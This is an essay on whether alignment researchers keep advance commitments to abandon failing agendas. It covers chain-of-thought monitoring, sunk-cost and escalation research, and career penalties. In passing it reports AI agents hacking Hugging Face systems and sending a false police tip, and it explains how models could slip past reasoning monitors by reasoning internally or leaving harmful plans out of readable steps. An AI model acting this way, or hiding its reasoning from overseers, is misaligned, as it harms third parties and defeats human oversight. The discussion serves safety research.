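# Keeping and breaking advance commitments to abandon alignment research agendas

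## What an advance commitment to abandon an agenda consists of

AI alignment research is technical work to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers intend, and to limit the damage when they do not. Some alignment researchers make an advance commitment, in which they state publicly, before the evidence is in, what result would lead them to leave or change an agenda.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes research meant to reduce the risk of catastrophes from future AI, such as mass loss of life or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommend measuring how well a system is aligned, studying what happens inside it when it produces an answer, supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and building safeguards that would work even against a system trying to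 cause harm. Smaller failures have already happened. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's internal AI agents spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and how Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, so anyone who works on them has to guess what they will be like. An agenda is a sustained line of research that rests on a few such guesses about how AI will work and what would make it safe. Arb Research, which surveys the field every year, sorted the work of 2025 into about 70 agendas in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The boundaries between agendas are loose. In the survey's *Methodology*, the reviewers say that similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" can make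 an agenda. They spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader from one of the listed organisations reported that its entry seemed to contain invented titles, so the figure of 70 is only a rough guide to the scale of the field.

Agendas rest on quite different assumptions. Work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, depends on true claims being easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues for trial and error, with about six "bumpers" to catch a badly aligned model. The proposal assumes that nobody will soon understand misalignment well enough to predict whether an attempt to align a model will succeed. Quick progress in theory would remove much of the reason for preferring trial and error.

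A person or group can commit only to ending their own work on an agenda, which means moving their people, time and money off it. Tgey have not left if they only publish a farewell essay or rename the project. No one can commit to ending an agenda that has no leader, such as the one Arb Research's reviewers call iterative alignment (nudging a model by correcting its outputs), which they roughly estimate occupies more than 500 full-time workers.

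### An invented commitment and its five parts

One agenda in the survey is chain-of-thought monitoring. Today's language models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and a second AI system can read those steps and flag an intention to misbehave.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information up through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a word or part of a word. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text written so far, so a long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. And because models first learn from human writing, they tend to use words roughly as people do. The paper also lists changes that could stop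 monitoring from working. More training that rewards right answers could let the text drift away from readable English. Training that rewards good-looking reasoning could make the text a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. New designs could carry out long chains of reasoning internally, as numbers, without producing text.

A group that works on this agenda could make the following commitment. Both the group and its statement are inventions.

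> This group of eight studies how to catch misbehaviour by reading what AI systems write as they reason. The work has little future if the most capable systems stop doing their hard reasoning in readable text. The *trigger* is that at least two of the three models leading a named public ranking score less than half of what the leading models of October 2025 score for coverage on a fixed set of 200 hard problems, with the same grading prompt and grading model for all. The *judge*, a named researcher at another institute who has never worked on this agenda, runs the test on the agreed *date*, 1 June 2028, and publishes the scores. If the trigger fires, the required *action* is that the group starts no further project on written reasoning and all eight members move to other work by 1 December 2028. If the group is still at this work on 2 December 2028, the *cost* is the unspent part of its grant,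 which it returns under an agreement the funder already holds.

The trigger is the observation that the group has agreed to act on. In this example it is based on coverage, a measure from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Coverage measures whether the written steps contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer, while a companion measure, legibility, captures whether a person can follow the steps. Any capable AI model can do the scoring with a set prompt, but the invented group fixes the grading model in advance because a stronger one might fill in missing steps itself and give incomplete reasoning a high score. The threshold of half the 2025 score is arbitrary, as any threshold would be, and the group sets it before knowing whether the result will fall above or below it.

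Even a careful trigger can miss the failure it is meant to detect. Emmons and colleagues intend their measures for how models reason by default, and say that developers still need separate tests for models that evade on purpose. A model could write full, fluent reasoning that left out a harmful plan, and the trigger would not fire even though the agenda was in serious trouble.

Vague wording causes a different problem, because members can disagree about whether the trigger has fired. Suppose the group had written only "if leading models stop reasoning in readable text". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a press report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Anyone who saw the headline on Chivers (2026), *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, might well conclude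 that the trigger had fired. But according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the change lets a model think for longer before each piece of written reasoning. The model still writes out its reasoning, but more of the work happens between the words. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* discusses whether this is the same as the wordless reasoning in *AI 2027*, a scenario whose critics had called that technology misleading. Then in November, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers concluded from two admittedly imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. Because that difficulty is a matter of degree, the eight members could argue for years about whether the vague trigger had been met, and each would have a job at stake.

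The trigger closely resembles the tripwire in AI policy, which is a finding about a model that its developer has committed to respond to with safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes as one criterion that a tripwire should connect to a plausible threat model, meaning a believable account of how harm would occur. By analogy, the trigger for abandoning a research agenda should bear on the agenda's core, the assumptions without which it would be a different agenda, and not just on an auxiliary hypothesis added to get a testable prediction.

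The remaining parts make it harder for the group to avoid abandoning the agenda. Without a set date, the group can always wait for the next model. If it promises only to "reconsider", a single meeting fulfills the promise. Without an outside judge, the people with the most to lose decide whether the trigger has fired. The penalty is whatever the group forfeits by continuing. Here it is grant money, but more often it would be reputation, which the group would lose only if somebody were keeping track.

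### Three strengths of statement

Few statements about failure would have all five parts, and it matters a great deal which ones are missing.

The weakest kind of advance commitment is a list of ways the agenda could fail. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list five assumptions behind their plans, the first being that the current way of building AI will remain dominant. They name two developments that would prove it false. One is that progress stalls before AI becomes capable of severe harm, in which case much of their research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. The other is that a new paradigm replaces the current one, in which case many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would need to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

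This is more candid than most research plans, and it gives outsiders something definite to look for. But it sets no date for checking whether a new paradigm has arrived, and it names no one to decide. Shah and colleagues also define the current paradigm broadly, as more computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. A model that reasoned without words would probably fit that definition as an algorithmic improvement, even though it could ruin chain-of-thought monitoring.

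A commitment to decide on a set date is stronger. The invented group might have written only that in June 2028 it would review the evidence and publish a decision on whether to continue. It would break that commitment if it skipped the review, but not if it held the review and published a decision to continue, whatever the scores were.

The strongest statement is a promise to leave, which specifies a trigger, a date and an action. Only a promise to leave can be broken by staying. A researcher who listed five ways the agenda could fail, saw one of them happen and stayed may have shown poor judgement, but the case is not evidence that researchers rarely honour their commitments, because the researcher never promised to leave.

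### Five outcomes

Suppose the invented group's scores are low on test day. If all eight members are doing other work by December, the group has *kept* its commitment.

The group might instead admit that its statement, as written, requires it to abandon the agenda, then publicly change the statement and explain why. For example, the judge might discover that the grading model gives lower scores to a new but perfectly readable style of abbreviation. The commitment is then *openly revised*, and readers can compare the old and new terms and decide for themselves whether the reason justifies the change.

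A *reinterpreted* commitment is harder to assess. A reinterpretation is a new reading of a prediction or goal that someone gives after the result is known and that allows the agenda to survive. In this example, the members deny that the result ever counted against their agenda. They say the assumption was always about dangerous plans, which still appear in the text, and that the scores fell only because models now skip routine steps. A reinterpretation may be an honest correction of a badly drafted sentence or a way to avoid the commitment, and the wording can be the same in either case.

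If June passes and nobody runs the test, the group has *silently dropped* its commitment, which is the outcome outsiders are least likely to notice. An earlier survey, the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". The 2025 edition has a "Graveyard" section for agendas known to be inactive, but a listing there is not evidence that anyone left because a prediction had failed, since an agenda can also go quiet because a grant ran out or a leader changed jobs.

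Finally, if the scores stay high, the commitment is *never triggered*, and the group neither keeps nor breaks it. This may mean either that the agenda is healthy or that the trigger was so lenient that nothing would have set it off.

Any measure of how often researchers keep these commitments has to exclude those whose trigger was never met. Suppose twenty groups promise to leave an agenda if a certain condition is met, and it is met for only six of them. If three of those six leave and three stay, the rate is three in six. Counting all twenty groups would give three in twenty and make them seem much less willing to leave than they are. Silently dropped commitments cause a different problem, because if nobody ran the test, nobody knows whether the group was obliged to leave.

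### Why commit in advance

A researcher could simply wait, look at the evidence in 2028 and decide then. The trouble is that the person who decides in 2028 has more to lose. By then the eight members will have two more years of papers behind them, students who chose the topic on their advice, and a grant with the agenda's name on it. Whether a halved coverage score is fatal is an easier question to answer fairly while little hangs on it. (Whether a plan made earlier gives a rational person any reason to act, once they see things differently, is a question of its own.)

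A dated trigger also lets outsiders check on an agenda by comparing a published score with a published threshold. Without one, funders and prospective students usually cannot tell slow progress from failure and have to take the word of the people working on the agenda. Arb Research's reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, so many people choosing an agenda were not in the field when its founders made their predictions.

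Alignment research may have a deadline. In most sciences, a group that spends ten years on a bad idea mainly wastes its own time, and others eventually find the answer. But Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and that AI systems that automate research could then speed up progress so much that little time would remain to notice problems and react. If that happens, a group that stays on a failed agenda from 2026 to 2029 will have used up most of the available time.

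These are reasons to make a commitment, but they don't show what people do when the date arrives. Some argue that sunk costs (time, money and effort that can't be recovered) and a researcher's sense of identity keep people on agendas they would otherwise leave. Others think the obstacle is external, because abandoning a line of work damages a researcher's career and funding. Others reply that persisting after a failed prediction is often rational, because the fault may lie somewhere other than in the agenda's central assumptions. And some doubt that there is much to explain, since researchers seldom make such commitments.

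## The case that sunk costs and identity keep researchers on failing agendas

Suppose the hypothetical chain-of-thought group gets scores on 1 June 2028 that are low enough that its eight members have to move to other work. On one view, a commitment is likely to break at this point, even if everyone is honest. People who have put years into a project tend to rate its chances more highly than newcomers do, and those who chose it may also interpret bad news about it more favorably. The members could look at the scores, sincerely conclude that the agenda still has a future, and stay.

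This view combines a claim about past spending with a claim about identity, meaning a researcher's sense of who they are and what they stand for. The psychological evidence is much stronger for the claim about spending.

### Money and effort already spent

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to carry on with something because of what one has already put into it. The best-known experiments on it are in Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one, the first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 were randomly charged the full $15, $13 or $8. They could all see the same plays, so the price should have made no difference to how often they went. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought as couples and counted the other 54 buyers' ticket stubs. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and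 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five, there was no significant difference.

The experiment is weak evidence. The early differences were significant on a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, but would not have been on the more usual two-sided test. Price had no significant effect over the season as a whole. If the effect of a sunk cost fades after six months, it can't explain much about why people stay on an agenda for years, unless each new year of work feels like a new cost.

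Arkes and Blumer got a far larger effect from a questionnaire about an aeroplane. Students imagined that they ran an airline company with a $10 million project to build a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a radar-proof plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last $1 million anyway. Another 60 students were asked whether to spend $1 million on building the same plane against the same rival, but their company had not started, and only 10 went ahead. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first project was also nearly finished and people may simply like to finish things, whereas research agendas seldom have a visible end.

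Two further groups of students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those told that their company had already spent the money and 34% among those told that it had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or they became optimistic to justify continuing. Either way, it makes advance commitments harder to keep, because a researcher who has grown more hopeful for no good reason will find it easier to believe that a failed test was a fluke.

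Arkes and Blumer argue that people reason this way because stopping amounts to admitting that the earlier money was wasted, and people hate to look wasteful. They also draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. To illustrate how this affects a decision, suppose that the pain of losing time grows with the square root of the months lost. A researcher has spent 36 months on an agenda and could spend 13 more, and success would be worth 49 months of work, just enough to make up for all the time spent.

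- If she leaves, she has lost 36 months for certain, and the pain is √36 = 6.
- If she stays and fails, she has lost 49 months, and the pain is √49 = 7. If she stays and succeeds, the pain is 0.
- Staying therefore feels better whenever 7 × (1 − *p*) is less than 6, where *p* is the chance of success. That is any chance above one in seven, or about 14%.

Someone who ignored the past and weighed every month equally would do 13 months of work for a prize worth 49 months only if the chance of success were above 13/49, or about 27%. When the chance is between 14% and 27%, the researcher stays even though she would do better to leave.

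Knowing about the fallacy may not help much. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine holding two non-refundable tickets for ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, when they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. About a third picked the $100 trip, and the share was much the same among students who had never taken economics and students whose economics course had covered sunk costs that very semester. (When Arkes and Blumer first put this question to students, more than half had picked the $100 trip, so the size of the effect varies a lot from one sample to the next.)

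Researchers mostly put thought and time into an agenda, and the money is usually somebody else's. That could make the sunk cost effect smaller. Soman (2001) found that sunk costs influenced people less when they had spent time than when they had spent money, a result that Petrov, Chan and colleagues later set out to replicate in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023).

The nearest laboratory equivalent to sunk intellectual effort is in *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered 36 people in a laboratory, and then 89 online, a long series of small "projects" to accept or refuse. Each project had a stated chance of success between 40% and 60%, and pursuing it required mental arithmetic. Some projects then turned out to need a second piece of arithmetic, and participants could either do it or abandon the project. In the two experiments,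 84% and 92% of participants were more willing to do the arithmetic when they had already done some for the same project. The difficulty of the earlier sum mattered only when the next sum was hard too.

Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate effort from time. Their design has another weakness, which is that participants reached the second decision only if they said yes to the first. Those offered a second hard sum had therefore already shown that they were willing to do hard sums, and that willingness may explain some of the apparent effect of past effort.

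Still, two meta-analyses support the effect. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 measurements of the effect of sunk money and found clear evidence for it, although its size depended on the kind of decision. They separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project, which include whether to leave an agenda. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* covers 20 experiments and reports a large effect overall, which was stronger when the imagined project involved information technology.

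### What three years on an agenda are worth

In most of these experiments, participants can learn nothing useful from what they have already done. The arithmetic in one project does not make that project more likely to succeed, and Bogdanov and colleagues told participants so. In research, past work can be informative, so a researcher who takes it into account is not always making a mistake.

A hypothetical researcher has spent three years trying to build a tool that detects deceptive plans inside a neural network, without a breakthrough. She has funding for two more years, which she could spend on this agenda or a new one. Success on either would be equally valuable. When she began, she thought there was a 50% chance that the method could work and, if it could, a 50% chance of a breakthrough each year.

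As a sunk cost, the three years are irrelevant to her decision because they are gone whether she stays or leaves.

The three years without a breakthrough are strong evidence about the difficulty that remains. They had only a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of happening if the method could work, and were certain if it could not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method can work has dropped from 1/2 to 1/9. Even a workable method has only a 3/4 chance of producing a breakthrough within two years, so the researcher's chance of success if she stays is 1/9 × 3/4 = 1/12, or about 8%.

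They also matter as skill. She can start work on this agenda tomorrow, whereas the new one would take her a year to learn. Suppose the new agenda looks exactly as promising as the old one did at the start. With only one productive year, her chance of success there is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 25%. Without the year of learning it would be 37.5%, so her existing skill gives her some reason to stay, but not enough, and she should switch.

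If a result in the third year had convinced her that the method can work, her chance over the next two years would be 75%, and she should stay. Without such a result, she should not give the old agenda credit beyond the 8% on the grounds that leaving would make the three years pointless.

The view that sunk costs keep researchers on failing agendas is hard to test outside a laboratory, because a researcher who stays because of her skills and one who stays because of her sunk costs do the same thing and may give the same reasons. Anyone who blames a broken commitment on sunk costs has to show that skill and information did not justify staying.

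### Being the person who chose

Sunk costs would affect anyone on the project, including a student who joined last month. According to the identity argument, the person who picked the agenda has a further reason to stay, because its failure would reflect badly on their judgement.

In the classic test of this idea, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a financial officer choosing whether a company's consumer or industrial products division would get $10 million for development. They then learned how each division had done five years later and divided another $20 million between the two. Staw varied whether students had made the first choice themselves or inherited it, and whether the chosen division had done well or badly. According to Bazerman's (1984) summary, students put extra money into the chosen division only when they had made the first choice themselves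 and it had gone badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

The usual explanation is self-justification, which Whyte (1993) describes as a need to prove one's competence to oneself and others. People try to meet that need by making their earlier decision succeed. Schultze (2012) reports a possible mechanism from two experiments, in which people responsible for starting a course of action evaluated information about it in a biased way, and this bias accounted for part of their tendency to reinvest. If alignment researchers do the same, the bias would undermine an advance commitment when someone has to decide what a result means. An agenda's founders would be most likely to reinterpret the trigger for abandoning it, and they would believe their reinterpretation.

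However, Staw's finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the study in Polish with the original script in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021). After excluding people who took too little or too much time, they had 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw, which gave them a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. They found no sign of escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever product was doing better, and having made the first choice themselves made no measurable difference.

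Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues reasonably left this step out of their replication, because it was not part of the hypothesis and might have affected the result by helping people remember the material. But a founder who has written the papers that argue for an agenda is closer to Staw's students than to the Polish participants. Responsibility may have an effect only once people have put their reasons on record.

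Other replication attempts have had mixed results. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 study as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered paper, reports partial support for Staw.

Sunk costs may also influence people who did not incur them. When Arkes and Blumer rewrote the aeroplane question to be about "Acme Airlines" instead of the student's own company, 37 of 58 students still wanted to finish a plane that was nearly built, while only 2 of 37 wanted to start one. Imagining oneself as president raised the share who would finish from 64% to 85%, but most of the effect was present without it. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants on costs incurred by the participants themselves or by someone else. Białek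 and colleagues cite one example from this work, in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because another person had put time and money into it.

Replacing an alignment group's founder may therefore not solve the problem. A new leader, or a funder who arrived later, could feel the same reluctance to let eight people's work go to waste.

### Public positions

An agenda is often publicly associated with its founder, who has given talks on why it matters and perhaps told younger researchers to build their careers on it. A founder who abandons the agenda has to take all of that back in front of the same audience.

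Audiences seem to reward people who persist. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 people. Observers saw decision makers who persisted with a course of action as more trustworthy than those who abandoned it, and entrusted them with 29% more money. This trust had some basis, since those who persisted returned 15% more of the money entrusted to them. So a researcher who expects to lose respect by abandoning an agenda may be right, whether or not it also damages their career.

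But Dorison and colleagues also found that people were just as likely to persist in private as in public. They suggest that people may have absorbed others' standards so thoroughly that they feel bound by them even without an audience. If so, keeping an agenda private would not make it easier to abandon.

An advance commitment tries to use researchers' wish to look consistent to get them to leave a failing agenda. Once the eight members have promised in public to leave if the scores fall below the threshold, staying would also be a reversal. Which choice looks worse then depends on whether their audience cares more about loyalty to the agenda or about the promise. For most researchers the agenda has the advantage, since they have defended it in dozens of papers and talks and made the promise once.

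The most famous account of people clinging to a public belief is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954, Dorothy Martin predicted that a flood would destroy the world and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their hired observers joined the group under cover. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin's closest followers believed more firmly than before and began to seek converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts, which people can relieve by finding others who share the belief. For decades, people could cite this case to argue that failed predictions make believers more stubborn.

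The story now appears to be false. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that the group had been recruiting well before the prophecy failed, and that afterwards Martin took back her prophecy and the group quickly dropped its beliefs, stopped seeking converts and broke up. He also accuses the researchers who wrote the book of knowing that its central claims were untrue. The observers also took an active part in the group. According to Bunk, a history website, Riecken rose to a high rank, and its members called him "Brother Henry".

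Kelly's is a single article, and other historians may read the archive differently. The evidence for cognitive dissonance also doesn't depend on one small group of believers. Arkes and Blumer, writing in 1985, cited numerous experiments in which people valued an unpleasant task more after working hard at it. But if Kelly is right, the case counts against the view it once supported. Martin's followers were deeply invested in a dated prediction whose result would be unmistakable, and they gave it up when the date passed. Festinger and his colleagues, who had published a striking theory, refused to give it up, though on Kelly's account they were hiding the truth from others and not from themselves.

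### MIRI's attempt to keep its identity small

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, has said publicly that it tries to guard against this problem. In a 2024 strategy update, its chief executive wrote that MIRI tries to follow the advice to "keep your identity small", which means tying as few beliefs as possible to the organisation's sense of itself, so that dropping one does not feel like a betrayal. If a belief or strategy that people associate with MIRI turns out to be wrong, he wrote, "we should just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on."

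MIRI's history gives this some weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to making such systems safe. Few reversals could be harder for a founder, because the belief he gave up was the reason the organisation existed. MIRI later changed its main focus several more times, including when it moved away from a research push that it judged in 2020 to have largely failed. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

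This is limited evidence against the identity view. MIRI wrote the account itself, and an organisation that prides itself on changing its mind has a reason to present its past as a series of clean breaks. It also kept its basic outlook. The update describes MIRI as a place for people who share "a loose set of intuitions about the challenges" of building smarter-than-human AI. MIRI moved to policy in 2023 partly because it had lost still more hope in technical solutions, and a group already known for pessimism could make that change without giving up its reputation. The 2003 reversal is much harder to reconcile with the identity view.

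Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the latest change. In a note to the update, one of them argued that research was still what the organisation did best in the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus. She may have been right. An organisation that finds it easy to leave an agenda can leave a good one too early, and keeping its identity small does not prevent that.

### From students to alignment researchers

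The people in these experiments were mostly students, theatregoers and paid online participants, and none were alignment researchers. The closest in occupation were the innovation managers in Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester's two experiments on new product development. Managers who had previously stuck with a failing project and managers who had previously dropped a promising one differed in how far they escalated their commitment the next time. A researcher's history of staying with or leaving agendas could well matter in the same way.

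Nobody knows whether the effects would be stronger or weaker among alignment researchers. A researcher has spent years on the agenda, while a student deciding the fate of an imaginary plane has spent nothing. The small boost that Arkes and Blumer got from telling students they were president might also be far larger for somebody who founded the agenda. On the other hand, a researcher has months to think and colleagues who will argue, while the student decides alone in a few minutes. Alignment researchers also tend to know what a sunk cost is, though the economics students did too.

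Direct evidence would have to come from comparing people within the field. When an agenda's prediction fails, the people working on it usually include founders, who chose the agenda, and later arrivals, who did not. If identity keeps people on the agenda, founders should leave at a lower rate than later arrivals with similar skills and prospects elsewhere, and they should be quicker to say that the result does not count. If both groups leave at about the same rate, identity is a poor explanation, and sunk costs, good reasons to persist or a lack of better options become more plausible.

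## The case that careers and funding punish abandonment

A researcher with no sunk-cost bias and no pride in her agenda might still stay on it after it fails, because she could lose her job by leaving. Suppose the eight members of the invented chain-of-thought group see the low scores in June 2028 and agree that the agenda is finished. Each of them still has to earn a living in 2029. If people who stay get paid and most people who leave don't, the group can break its commitment even though nobody misjudged the evidence.

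If grants and jobs keep people on a failing agenda, better terms for leaving should be enough to get them to abandon it. The psychological explanations don't predict this. A founder who stays because the agenda is part of who he is would be much less likely to leave for an extra year of funding.

### What a researcher gives up by leaving

The first loss is expertise. A member of the group can tell from experience which monitoring results won't reproduce and how long an experiment will take. Little of that will help her if she moves to, say, removing dangerous knowledge from trained models. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, point out that most scientists who drop their expertise altogether can't quickly make up for the time and effort of retraining, and that the first effect is a drop in their output.

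A researcher who abandons an agenda also loses her collaborators, who know her strengths and have half-finished papers with her name on them. It helps a little if all eight members of her group promise to leave by the same date, since nobody has to go alone, but they may still end up working apart.

Changing agendas also leaves a gap in her publications. If she needs a year to learn the new area and six months to finish a first paper, anyone who assesses her in the meantime sees no papers after 2028.

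The head of the group also has to think about two engineers who joined because they were good at monitoring, and a doctoral student who is halfway through a thesis on it. A decent person might continue the project for another year for their sake, and it would be odd to call that a bias.

The grant may be the largest problem. The group won its money by promising progress on written reasoning, and renewal depends on showing some. A finding that the approach doesn't work may be the most useful part of the final report, but it gives the funder no reason to pay for more of the same. A proposal on a new topic has to compete with proposals from people who already work on it. Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals and favoured those that extended an established line of research. They attribute this less to individual bias than to the difficulty of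 judging work in areas that don't yet have a community of qualified reviewers.

Some of these losses matter to the field as well as to the researcher. When an expert on monitoring becomes a beginner at something else, alignment research loses a year of her skilled work, and a fair decision should count that loss. But the field loses very little if her publication record has a gap, or if one researcher gets a grant instead of another who is equally good. The career argument depends on losses of this second kind, which affect the person who leaves and hardly anyone else.

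### How changing direction affects later work

The main evidence on the penalty for switching is Hill and colleagues' *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). It found that new work in science and technology had less impact the further it departed from the same researchers' previous work.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an unnamed reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised the data but thought other explanations remained open. One is that work in a new area may take longer to get noticed, in which case citation counts would make it look worse than it is. Bao and colleagues cite research in which people without a clear disciplinary identity had more impact in the long run but waited longer for recognition. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals, instead of fields, to measure how far someone had moved,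 and thought the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving.

The timing objection is important to historians of science but matters less to the researcher, because recognition in eight years won't help her if her grant comes up for renewal in two.

A more serious difficulty is that most researchers who stay in their area have not just watched their agenda fail. The pivot penalty means that researchers who move far from their earlier work do worse than those who stay close to it. The chain-of-thought group needs to know how researchers do when they stay on an agenda that has stopped working, which could easily be worse than moving.

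The penalty also seems to apply at the very start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty in doctoral admissions for applicants who want to change discipline, even though they have not yet built up the expertise and networks that an established scientist would lose. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from somebody who published in the new discipline, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

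Evaluators may doubt newcomers to a field for reasons unrelated to a break in their record, and a well-placed supporter may remove much of that doubt. Both points apply to researchers who change alignment agendas, but that is a much smaller step than changing disciplines, because they often keep the same models and programming tools and many of the same readers. If the penalty grows with the size of the move, theirs should be fairly small.

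### What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies

Researchers choose when to leave an agenda, which makes it hard to separate the effects of leaving from the reasons they left. The timing of a leading scientist's death, however, has little to do with whether their ideas are good. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used such deaths in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* to test Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

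They started from 12,935 elite life scientists and picked out the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. To find each one's research areas, they took the papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, then used an algorithm that searches for similar articles by keywords, titles and abstracts. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 more around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, and tracked how publication in the two sets diverged after the death. They left out the dead scientists' own papers, so any drop had to come from other people publishing less.

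Former co-authors published 20.7% less in the affected subfields than they otherwise would have, and non-collaborators published 8.6% more. After five years the increase had offset the decline. Most of the extra work came from people who had done little or nothing in the subfield before, and much of it was very good, at least by citations. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations.

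Hardly any of the 452 eminent scientists had been in a position to keep rivals out. Only three had sat on a panel of the main US funder of medical research in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge someone so prominent. In subfields where the dead scientist had raised an above-average amount of money, work by non-collaborators grew by about 18% after the death, compared with 1% elsewhere. They warn that such comparisons show only correlation.

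Azoulay and colleagues did not observe whether anyone's theory had failed, and the newcomers' papers mostly did not overturn earlier work, so the study does not show that scientists cling to bad ideas until they die. The newcomers wrote these papers instead of others and published no more in total than they otherwise would have. The effect came mostly from the deaths of younger stars, which does not fit the picture of an ageing scientist who holds everyone back. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory.

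The 20.7% fall among co-authors is the most interesting result for the career argument. It suggests that people's work on a topic depends heavily on the person at its centre, so a junior member who leaves while the founder is still active might give up a lot of support. But the co-authors may also have published less because they had lost a skilled collaborator or were grieving. The arrival of outsiders is relevant to a different problem. If outsiders stay away from an agenda while a famous founder runs it, an independent test showing that it has failed may take years to appear.

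All of this evidence comes from academic life science. Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pattern extends to other fields or to research inside companies, and much alignment research happens inside companies.

### Jobs and money in alignment research

Alignment is tiny by comparison. Roughly 1,250 people worked on AI safety of any kind in 2025. Excluding the 500 or more who worked on iterative alignment leaves an average of about ten people for each of the other agendas in Arb Research's survey. This average is crude because the two estimates don't count quite the same people. When a researcher moves to an agenda that small, the only experts who can judge her first proposal may be those already working on it.

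Alignment research has few funders. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for a survey by Arb Research that lists it as a backer of both work on AI assistants that learn what people want and research into removing dangerous knowledge from models. The survey lists four other backers for the first, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For the second, it lists the MacArthur Foundation, two government institutes and some AI companies. A researcher who loses the confidence of a funder like Coefficient Giving can't easily find another.

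However, a funder that supports many agendas has less reason than the researchers do to care which of them survives. If Coefficient Giving funds both a failing project and a promising one, it gains when somebody moves from the first to the second. It could be generous to people who leave, whereas a funder that backed a single agenda would have to admit that its bet had gone wrong.

Grant length could matter as much as the number of funders. A one-year grant gives a researcher a natural time to drop an agenda, which a five-year grant doesn't. But a short grant could also make it hard to start a new agenda, because if learning a new area takes a year, she will have nothing to put in her next application when it is due.

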